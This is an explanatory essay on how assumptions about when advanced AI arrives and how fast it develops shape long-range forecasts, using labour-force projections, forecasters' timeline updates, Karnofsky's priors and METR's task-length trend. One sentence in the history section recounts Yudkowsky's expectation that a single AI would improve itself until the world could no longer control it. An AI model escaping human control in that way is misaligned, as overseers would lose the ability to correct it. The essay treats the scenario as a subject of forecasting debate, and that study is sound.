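# How assumptions about when advanced AI arrives, and how fast it develops, shape predictions about the future

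## Timelines, takeoff and the assumption inside every long-range prediction

Any forecast that reaches decades ahead, whether of jobs, economic growth, population or public debt, contains an assumption about artificial intelligence (AI), often unstated. That assumption is mostly about two quantities, the timeline and the speed of takeoff. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from a stated level of ability or effect to a much higher one, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. Professional AI forecasters often argue about both. Economists and demographers seldom use either word, but their projections depend on the same two quantities.

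### The American labour force in 2050

The number of Americans in the labour force in 2050, meaning those who have a job or are looking for one, will be the population multiplied by the participation rate. Most people start with the population projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the civilian population aged 16 or over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, will grow from 277 million in 2026 to 301 million in 2056. Interpolating between the two gives about 296 million for 2050.

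The participation rate is harder to predict. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of economists to forecast the rate in 2050, first taking every possibility into account and then assuming AI reaches specific levels of capability by 2030. The labour-force totals below apply each rate to the same 296 million people.

| Forecast for 2050 | Picture of AI | Participation rate | Labour force |
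|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, slow case | A capable assistant in 2030 | 59.2% | 175 million |
| Economists, everything weighed | A mixture of slow, moderate and rapid progress | 58.3% | 173 million |
| Economists, rapid case | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks in 2030 | 55.0% | 163 million |
| CBO (average for 2046 to 2050) | One modest boost to productivity | 62.1% | 184 million |

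The economists' three answers come from one panel looking at one ageing country, so the gap of 12 million workers between the slow and rapid cases is roughly the effect of changing the assumption about AI. Karger and colleagues put the gap at about 10 million because they use today's smaller population and round down. They also warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways.

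AI explains only part of the 21 million gap between CBO and the rapid case. CBO's rate is about three points above even the slow case, and AI can't explain much of that difference. The economists presumably expect ageing, or the decline in participation over the last two decades, to lower the rate more than CBO does.

### Date and speed are separate questions

A timeline for advanced AI needs a threshold for what counts as advanced, and forecasters use several. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Someone can consistently expect AGI in 2030 and transformative AI in 2045 if she thinks AGI will take fifteen years to change society that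 much.

Knowing when AGI arrives tells a forecaster little about how long the next stage lasts. Suppose that "soon" means AGI by 2035 and "late" means after 2050, and that superintelligence follows within two years in a fast takeoff and after twenty or more in a slow one. Ordinary life might then go like this:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | A student enrols to train for a profession and finds, before graduating, that AI is better at all of it. | An accountant hands a little more of the job to AI each year and has time to retrain, perhaps twice. |
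| **AGI late** | Life in 2050 resembles today's with older neighbours, and some years later most careers change almost at once. | Today's children work and retire much as their parents did, and their grandchildren live through the change. |

If AGI comes late (the bottom row), a labour-force forecast that stops at 2050 and projects from past trends still roughly holds, whether AI develops quickly or slowly. That isn't true of a forecast for 2070. If AGI comes early (the top row), workers and schools have two years to adjust if development is fast, or most of a career if it is slow.

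Even then, AI may be able to do a kind of work before it does much of that work in practice. This delay is the *diffusion gap*. If the gap is long enough, the student in the first cell might still find a job, because employers, regulators and customers would not yet have adapted to what AI can do.

When AGI arrives and how fast it then develops are separate questions, but their answers may be related. According to one argument, a late arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, because the world will have far more computing hardware by then and developers could run the first AGI on all of it at once. A forecaster who accepts this argument should give the combination of late arrival and fast takeoff a higher probability than she would get by multiplying the two separate probabilities. However, takeoff speed may depend mostly on the technology itself and little on the date.

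### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. An *unconditional forecast* takes every possibility into account, including all the courses AI might take. The economists' 55.0% is conditional and their 58.3% is unconditional. The 58.3% already includes the effects of AI, weighted by how likely the economists thought each course was, so it is not a forecast for a world without much AI, though it is easy to misread as one.

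In principle the unconditional figure is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by probability. The economists on average gave the slow case 38.6%, a moderate case 47.4% and the rapid case 14.0%. For participation in the moderate case, HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* lists 57.0%. That gives

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 ≈ 57.6%.

The panel's actual answer was a little higher, at 58.3%. A small mismatch is expected because the rule is exact for means, and these participation rates are medians across respondents.

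A reader can redo the same calculation with other probabilities. If the rapid case rises from 14% to 60% and the other two shrink in proportion, the average falls to about 56.2%, or some 4 million fewer workers. The drop is this small because the economists' central estimate for the rapid case is itself fairly mild. They were far from sure of that estimate. HCAMag gives their range for the rapid case as 45.5% to 61.0%, or 135 million to 181 million workers. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it will come, so settling the timeline would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

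### Why a distribution differs from a date

When forecasters quote a single year for the arrival of AGI, they usually mean the *median date*, by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. The median alone doesn't show how widely they spread their probability across other years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single likeliest year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. His 80% range ran from 2027, by which he gave a 10% chance of arrival, to some time after 2050, when the chance reached 90%.

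One of the best-known advocates of short timelines gave at least a 10% chance that no such AI would exist in 2050. Nearly all these distributions have a long tail of later dates, because the arrival can't be earlier than now but could be decades later than expected. Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, so the median alone is a poor summary.

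Median forecasts also change, sometimes quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

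Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion. The economists in the survey had finished answering by February, so their 14% for rapid progress doesn't reflect this evidence.

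Lifland and colleagues' SAR date depends on their assumption that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, so quoting "2027" without that condition misstates their forecast.

### How the framing arose

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters today often discuss a narrower version, the *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI software and so becomes better at improving it further. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge popularised an older and looser term, *singularity*, for a takeoff so fast that ordinary prediction breaks down. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

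The speed of AI development became a subject of its own in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Much of their disagreement was about whether growth would happen in one place or everywhere. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues the competing meanings of the term and sets out both positions. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself until the world could no longer control it. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a few, would get so far ahead of everyone else. He also argued that machine intelligence could let the whole economy double in a matter of months, so the common description of his view as "slow" is misleading.

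In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between a roughly human-level system and one vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. From 2018 other researchers looked for definitions that outsiders could check against data, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's, which depends on how quickly world output doubles. The labels never gained a standard meaning. A two-year transition is moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast in the table above, so "fast" and "slow" mean little without a number and an explanation of what it measures.

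### Why some forecasters settle AI first and most do not

The people who later took up this debate, many of them associated with the rationalist website LessWrong and groups such as the AI Futures Project, treat AI as the first thing to settle in any long-range forecast. They reason that if AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, growth, wages, medicine and tax revenue will all change, whereas a shift in the birth rate would do little to change when AI arrives.

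In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky estimated a better than 10% chance by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060, of AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Those estimates are now dated, but the argument holds even at a low probability. A 10% chance of an event that would change every other part of a forecast deserves attention before anyone refines details such as the fertility rate.

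Karnofsky also considered the objection that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries and does not change that fast. He thought this was reasonable, and said it made him especially sceptical that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. But he replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run, so the steady recent past may be a poor guide.

Demographers start instead with the people already alive. As the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out, these include every native-born American who will be 25 or over in 2050. Demographers then make smaller adjustments for immigration, death rates and participation. CBO projects the population from fertility, mortality and net immigration, mostly by extending past trends. After 2028, it assumes death rates will fall at their average pace from 1950 to 2019. These inputs matter a good deal. Between January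 2025 and January 2026, CBO cut its projected population for 2055 by 8 million people, chiefly because it expected less immigration in the next few years and fewer births over the whole period.

Budget forecasters also follow a rule. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so a case with a 14% probability barely changes its forecast. CBO does count AI as one influence among many. It estimates that AI will make US output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been (Fortune, 2026), and its February 2026 budget outlook sets faster productivity growth from AI against the slow growth of an ageing labour force.

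The demographers' argument is strong for the number of people but much weaker for the number of workers. Birth records show how many people were born in 2005, but not how many of them will have jobs at 45. Participation, which the argument treats as a minor adjustment, is what falls in the economists' rapid scenario. CBO can reasonably keep to its rule, but a pension fund or finance ministry that must also withstand unlikely outcomes needs the conditional forecasts as well.

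### The steps, in order

A forecaster who wants the AI assumption out in the open has to:

1. Find what the existing prediction already assumes about AI.
2. Choose the threshold to date, and write down exactly what would count as reaching it.
3. Estimate the arrival date as a distribution.
4. Estimate the speed of takeoff, with its start and end points stated.
5. Estimate the diffusion gap for the outcome in question, since hospitals and software firms will not adopt AI at the same pace.
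6. Combine date, speed and gap into a few conditional forecasts, then weight them to get an unconditional one.
7. Check the result against past technological change and against forecasts by people who assumed something else.

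## Finding the AI assumption in a prediction

A forecaster can deal with AI in three ways. She can extend past trends without mentioning AI. She can make a conditional forecast that openly excludes a takeoff, usually with a phrase such as "assuming no singularity". Or she can make an unconditional forecast that weighs every case. All three methods can produce the same number, but its meaning depends on the method.

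Suppose three people predict in 2021 that the world economy will be a bit less than twice as large by 2040, but an AI takeoff makes it five times as large. The first person extended the past trend and was wrong. The second predicted only what would happen without a takeoff, so her forecast doesn't apply, and anyone who used it as a general forecast made a mistake. The third weighed all the possibilities and may have given an economy that large a 10% chance, and one outcome can't show whether that was too low.

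Forecasters who extend a trend, as demographers mostly do, have to choose a curve, so the method is less neutral than it looks. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who studies technological growth, fitted an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, to internet adoption. He expected the share of people online to settle at about 72%. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that the American figure is now about 92% and still rising. Modis meant the number only as a rough illustration, but most of the error came from the choice of curve. Someone who extends today's productivity growth to 2050 likewise assumes that AI won't change that growth much, whether or not she thought about AI.

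Taking a weighted average of every case avoids this, but the average may not describe any likely future. If a forecaster thinks the participation rate will be either 60% or 40%, with equal probability, her average is 50%, which she doesn't expect to see. Readers need the separate cases as well as the average.

### Telling the three apart

Forecasters rarely announce their method, but a reader can usually work it out by asking:

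1. *If the forecaster learned tonight that AGI would arrive in 2030, would she change the number?* If she weighed every case, she would. If she excluded a takeoff, she would keep the number and might say it no longer applied. If she only extended a trend, she probably has no answer ready.
2. *Does she give rapid AI progress a probability?* Nobody can weigh cases without one. A paragraph that lists AI among the "risks" to a forecast, with no probability, has usually had no effect on the main figure.
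3. *Which years supply the trend?* Growth since 1950 and growth since the invention of farming lead to very different futures.
4. *What exactly does her condition exclude?* "No singularity" might rule out only a runaway superintelligence, or it might rule out any AI much better than today's.
5. *After adding the condition, did she go back and change her other predictions?* People skip this step most often, and a well-known list of predictions for 2040 shows why it matters.

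Some forecasts, such as CBO's budget projections, extend past trends and add one modest AI effect. So a forecaster who mentions AI hasn't necessarily considered larger effects.

### A list for 2040 without a takeoff

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers of LessWrong what would probably happen by 2040 even if no extremely powerful AGI or intelligence explosion came first. He wanted a picture of business as usual that any sensible person would plan for. He started the discussion with 19 predictions written from memory, many of which extended trends he had looked up earlier. Eight of them are below, with how each stood a little over five years later. Two mention GPT-3, which was OpenAI's leading language model when he wrote them.

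| Kokotajlo's expectation for 2040 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A billion people talk to chatbots every day | More than a billion use ChatGPT every week |
| Developers have trained models with 100,000 times GPT-3's computation | About 1,600 times, and on trend for 2028 |
| Models the size of GPT-3 are cheap enough to run for free | In effect true |
| Computing for AI costs a hundredth as much | On trend for the mid-2030s |
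| Energy costs a tenth as much | Nowhere near for ordinary electricity |
| Cars drive themselves | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| A robot that can unload a dishwasher, climb stairs and open doors costs under $50,000 | A $20,000 robot that still needs human help |
| World output is a bit less than double | Roughly on trend |

The chatbot entry will probably come true more than a decade early. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. Weekly use is a weaker test than daily use, but ChatGPT also has large competitors. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

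For the training entry, a reader can work out a date. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer performs, so Kokotajlo's target is about 3 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. It also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The remaining factor is about 60, and

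log 60 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.5 years.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, which gives a date around the start of 2028, though it could easily be later. Epoch AI warns in a separate analysis that the top companies may soon use so much of the world's AI computing that their own computing can grow only as fast as chip production. But even if growth slowed to one doubling a year, developers would reach the target in about 2031.

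Models as good as GPT-3 are already free to users, and OpenAI pays for part of its free service with advertising. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chips have improved more slowly. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch estimate that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power every year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes eleven or twelve years, which is still about five years ahead of Kokotajlo's deadline.

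The entries that involve roads, homes and power grids look weaker. Kokotajlo himself had doubts about driverless cars. Companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, but nearly every other car still needs a driver. On energy, one commenter noted that transmission makes up 13% of the cost of electricity and distribution 31%. Even free solar panels would therefore leave 44% of the bill, while a tenfold fall would leave only 10%. Kokotajlo then limited his confidence mainly to the energy that runs large AI models, since developers can build data centres next to the panels.

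The household robot already meets Kokotajlo's price. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO, a slow, soft-bodied machine from the company 1X that runs for four hours on a charge. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reports that 1X plans to deliver it to its first American homes by the end of 2026. When the robot can't manage a chore, a 1X employee can help remotely at a scheduled time. The news site OODA Loop reports that 1X hasn't specified which chores NEO will do entirely on its own at launch. Kokotajlo's entry was about what a robot can do, so it remains open.

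World output has recently grown by a little over 3% a year. The increase in this entry, slightly less than a doubling in nineteen years, requires growth of about 3.4% a year, so it is close to a plain extension of the trend.

### The objection to the list

One commenter thought the AI entries fitted badly with the condition that AGI has not taken off by 2040. The commenter argued that the most likely reason for AGI not taking off is that AI stalled. Larger models would have kept improving at the kinds of problem they already handled, but the methods would have failed on most real-world problems, especially those without huge data sets or outside controlled settings. Another "AI winter" would have followed, as after earlier booms.

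Life in that world differs from the list. Companies use AI to draw video-game scenery, translate, summarise, and write text that nobody reads closely. Chatbots are somewhat better than in 2021, but people still consider them a poor substitute for a person and use them hardly more than before. Self-driving cars are demonstrated regularly and still expected soon, but they can't yet handle rare situations on the road. Companies stop spending large sums on large models, so AI never becomes a major consumer of energy.

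Kokotajlo replied that he had tried to allow for this by listing only the AI developments that seemed "locked in", with or without AGI. Of the 100,000-fold increase in training computation, he expected a factor of 100 to come from cheaper computing. Most of the rest would come from higher spending, and he found it hard to imagine that nobody would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2040. He said an AI winter could prevent that spending, but would be a break from the trend. He also called the commenter's picture plausible, and admitted that he found such a world hard to think about because he didn't expect it to happen.

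Later evidence supports both of them. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year while the computation used has risen fivefold. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and extra spending accounts for the rest, a larger share than Kokotajlo had expected. That makes the entry more vulnerable to the objection, because a stall would cut off funding.

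But the funding hasn't stopped. Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure and equipment at close to $1 trillion a year, and chatbots have far more users than the commenter's scenario allowed for. If AI stalls now, most of Kokotajlo's software entries will already have come true or nearly so. The list could then turn out fairly accurate for a world without a takeoff, but only because AI stalled later than the commenter expected.

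The two also disagreed about what would count as a warning that AGI was near. Kokotajlo asked whether self-driving cars or billion-dollar models in 2025 would persuade the commenter. The commenter said that self-driving cars would be significant evidence, because they would show that AI could handle messy real situations, but that billion-dollar models would add little, because spending reflects how close people think AGI is, and they may be wrong. By the same reasoning, today's investment is weaker evidence about timelines than what the resulting models can do.

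### Why a condition changes the rest of the forecast

A worked example shows the general problem. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster gave a takeoff by 2040 a 50% chance. She thought a billion people would use chatbots daily by then with 95% probability if a takeoff came and 60% if it didn't. Her overall probability was

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

If she now writes "assuming no takeoff", the right figure is 60%, not 77.5%, because part of the 77.5% came from the futures she has just excluded. The numbers are invented, but assuming no takeoff lowers the probability of any outcome that is more likely with a takeoff than without one.

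The reasoning also works backwards. If a billion people do use chatbots daily, her probability of a takeoff should rise from 50% to about 61% (0.475 ÷ 0.775). So when Kokotajlo's AI entries come true early, that is some evidence that a takeoff will come by 2040, in which case the list will never apply. About a year and a half after posting it, he wrote that the predictions were holding up fairly well and that the list's condition looked increasingly unlikely to hold.

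Some predictions hardly change when a forecaster assumes there will be no AI takeoff. The number of people born in 2000, for example, is the same either way. Predictions about world output change a lot, because most of the ways it could grow fivefold by 2040 involve a takeoff. Jobs, energy demand and company profits fall somewhere in between, and the forecaster has to reconsider each of them.

To do that, she should ask why the takeoff didn't happen. The technology might have stalled, as the commenter imagined, in which case investment would collapse but people would keep using existing chatbots. Governments might instead have banned the training of stronger models, while existing ones could go on spreading through the economy and make their owners a good deal of money. Another commenter suggested a war between China and the United States over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced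 chips. Computing would then become scarce, and world output would fall well short of Kokotajlo's figure. Or AI might have kept improving at a moderate pace, and only in this case would nearly the whole list come true. "No takeoff by 2040" covers all four possibilities, so a forecaster who uses the phrase should say which she has in mind or give each a probability.

### What to assume by default

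Many forecasters would reply that they leave AI out because the claim that it will transform the world within decades is extraordinary, and whoever makes it should have to prove it. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the same first reaction and tried to find out how much proof the claim needs.

Karnofsky turned the objection "that's too wild" into a starting probability. Most start-ups don't become Google, so a founder who expects hers to begins with a tiny probability and needs strong evidence to raise it. For transformative AI, the starting probability depends heavily on what AI is compared with. If someone reasons that few centuries can be the most important in history, the chance for this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky thinks that comparison leaves out too much, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries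 than in all earlier history combined.

He prefers to start from how long people have been trying to build such AI. The mathematics comes from an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. In the simplest version, if an effort has failed for *n* years and nobody knows how hard the task is, the chance that it will fail for another *m* years is

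(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 it had run for 65 years. The chance of another 15 years of failure is 66 ÷ 81, or about 81%, so the chance of success by 2036 is about 19%. The Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky cites uses more cautious starting assumptions. Its best guesses for AGI are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These estimates are based only on how long people have tried, how much they have invested and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded, not on what AI can do.

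Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. That is clearly right for 2036, where his own 2021 estimate was only a little above the starting point of 8%. For 2060 he had to get from 13% to about 50%, which requires evidence nearly seven times as likely in a world where such AI arrives by 2060 as in one where it doesn't. Good evidence can be that strong, but a hunch would not be enough. From a starting point of 1 in 1,000 he would have needed evidence about a thousand times as likely, so the choice of starting point settles most of the argument before anyone looks at AI itself.

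He also thinks we can infer little from the lack of a visible countdown to advanced AI. AI doesn't gain abilities in the order children do, so we can't project a date by watching it pass the exams for ten-year-olds, then those for eleven-year-olds, and so on up to original research. It beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before it could reliably tell a dog from a cat. He compares the situation to heating water from 70°F to 150°F. There are no bubbles yet, but someone watching the thermometer knows they will come at 212°F.

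The comparison is imperfect because we know the boiling point of water, but nobody knows how much computation or skill makes AI transformative. Measured trends can show that computation and skill are increasing quickly, but the forecaster has to choose the threshold based on some broader view of intelligence and technology.

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that such broader views decide most of the debate. They contrast "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, with a looser group of sceptics. In their view the two disagree less about AI itself than about three questions that science can't settle:

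- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell?
- How far ahead, and from how long a stretch of history, can anyone predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue at its present pace or stagnate?

The last question depends on whether new ideas outpace the bottlenecks that hold innovation back. Sceptics can cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated in 2020 that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If so, society must double its research effort every 13 years or so to keep up the same pace. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an outright transformationalist, argues that each technology levels off but the next one climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long that will take. The early part of an S-curve looks almost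 exactly like an exponential, so the data so far can't easily show which of them is right.

The opinions of AI researchers may not settle it either. Fisher and Severini note that the surveys Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* had a low response rate, and about two-thirds of respondents came from conferences the surveys' creators had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer.

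From this they conclude that transformationalists have a lot to prove. To show that AGI is on the horizon, a transformationalist must argue that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history is regular enough to project over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They also worry that the belief can be partly self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

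This case is strong against anyone who calls the transformation certain, but weaker against a forecaster who gives it a 10% or even a 50% chance. A forecast of jobs or output depends on whether a machine does the work, not on whether it is truly intelligent, so most of the first question is irrelevant to it. If progress follows an S-curve that levels off somewhere above human ability, the effect on the labour force could be just as large as if progress stayed exponential.

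Predictions of steady growth also depend on assumptions about AI. Fisher and Severini say that any position on AI's long-term effects must answer all three questions, openly or by assumption, and they criticise Modis's S-curves as well as Kurzweil's exponentials. An economist who projects 2% growth to 2060 has assumed that innovation and its bottlenecks will stay in balance for decades. She would have a different default if she extrapolated from a different period of history. One projection that Karnofsky cites extrapolates from all of economic history and arrives at explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, although its creator advises reading it loosely, as a sign that an upswing is plausible.

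For a narrow question, or one that ends in a few years, it is still reasonable to exclude a takeoff explicitly and work out the rest. A forecast that reaches 2050 should include some probability of a takeoff. Leaving it out treats it as impossible, which even Fisher and Severini don't believe, though they stress how hard it is to make the case for transformation.

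## Choosing what to date and estimating when it arrives

Forecasters who assign a probability to advanced AI have to choose which event counts as its arrival, and the thresholds in common use lead to dates decades apart.

The AI Futures Project dates three milestones, two of which concern work inside AI companies. Its most recent dates for an automated coder are in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023 about machines that outdo people at everything.

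| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
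| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Alexander's AGI | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Better at every task | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 2047 |
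| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 2116 |

The answers in the last two rows are 69 years apart, which is odd. An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The researchers probably had no settled date in mind, so their answers depended largely on how the question was worded.

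Their answers are also dated, because they came about a year before the first reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem before answering. Karger and colleagues' survey is more recent, but it used a different threshold and covered a different profession, economists.

Alexander's 2034 estimate may be out of date too. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, and Lifland's dates changed a lot in November.

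The right threshold depends on the prediction. Someone forecasting employment needs a date for AI that can do ordinary jobs, and should estimate the diffusion gap separately, as Alexander does. A SAR would directly replace only a few thousand people, but it matters to an employment forecast because automated researchers might quickly produce the AI that can do everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, says people also use "timelines" to refer to other events, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

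### Asking people for a date

In the researcher survey, some respondents named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive by certain fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%.

Individual answers varied wildly around that median, and the combined 80% ranges run from a few years to centuries, as Toby Ord points out in an essay for Forethought. The expected wait also shrank by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A survey records opinions without the reasons for them, so a reader can't tell which respondents would change their minds after a new result. People who are good at building AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting it.

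Forecasting platforms deal with the staleness by letting people revise their forecasts. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution, and the site combines the entries into a running estimate. Over five years, the average forecast there fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. The drop shows how fast a platform's estimate can respond, but it also means the earlier forecasts were far off if the later ones are right.

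A forecasting platform needs precise conditions for deciding that AGI has arrived, and an AI might meet them without being able to do most people's jobs. Forecasters can be scored only on questions that have already closed, so nobody has a track record on AGI. They also mostly read the same reports and blog posts, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

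### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR produced the best-known trend in the field. To put models of enormously different ability on one scale, its researchers measured tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of problems, from software steps that take a person a second to research projects that take about eight hours. For each model, METR found the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Plotting those lengths against the models' release dates gives a doubling time.

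Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, could manage tasks of about 50 minutes, and the length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. To get a date, the forecaster picks a longer task and counts the doublings. A working month is about 167 hours, as METR's Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum, or 200 times as long as 50 minutes:

log 200 ÷ log 2 ≈ 7.6 doublings.

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, they will reach month-long tasks in about August 2029. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that it was doubling every four months, and at that pace they would get there in about September 2027.

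Both dates are for when AI would succeed half the time. Kinniment noted that AI usually needs to be more reliable to be useful on longer tasks, and that the prediction depends on hardware continuing to improve at about its present rate.

Turning task length into a date for AGI, or even for an automated coder, is harder. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. In April Kokotajlo cut his requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. People also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster, and the predictions depend heavily on the answer.

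The measurements have also become less certain. Understanding AI explains that METR could hardly put an upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore have been a statistical artefact. Other measures make an artefact less likely over the longer period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures and checked how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

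The tasks in METR's graph are a narrow sample of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the graph measures software engineering. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, while much office work has neither. *Second Thoughts* concluded in 2025 that the trend offered little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts of the time.

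### Extrapolating how much AI speeds up researchers

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to prefer another quantity, *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. The simplest version needs only three numbers. Lifland and colleagues list Kokotajlo's as a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

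5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier, because he also used the group's fuller model, in which automation speeds up further progress.

The endpoint is clearer than with task lengths, but the starting point is hard to measure. METR tried to measure it directly by timing developers with and without AI, and found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. But METR (2026) warned in February that this figure was unreliable and probably too low. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

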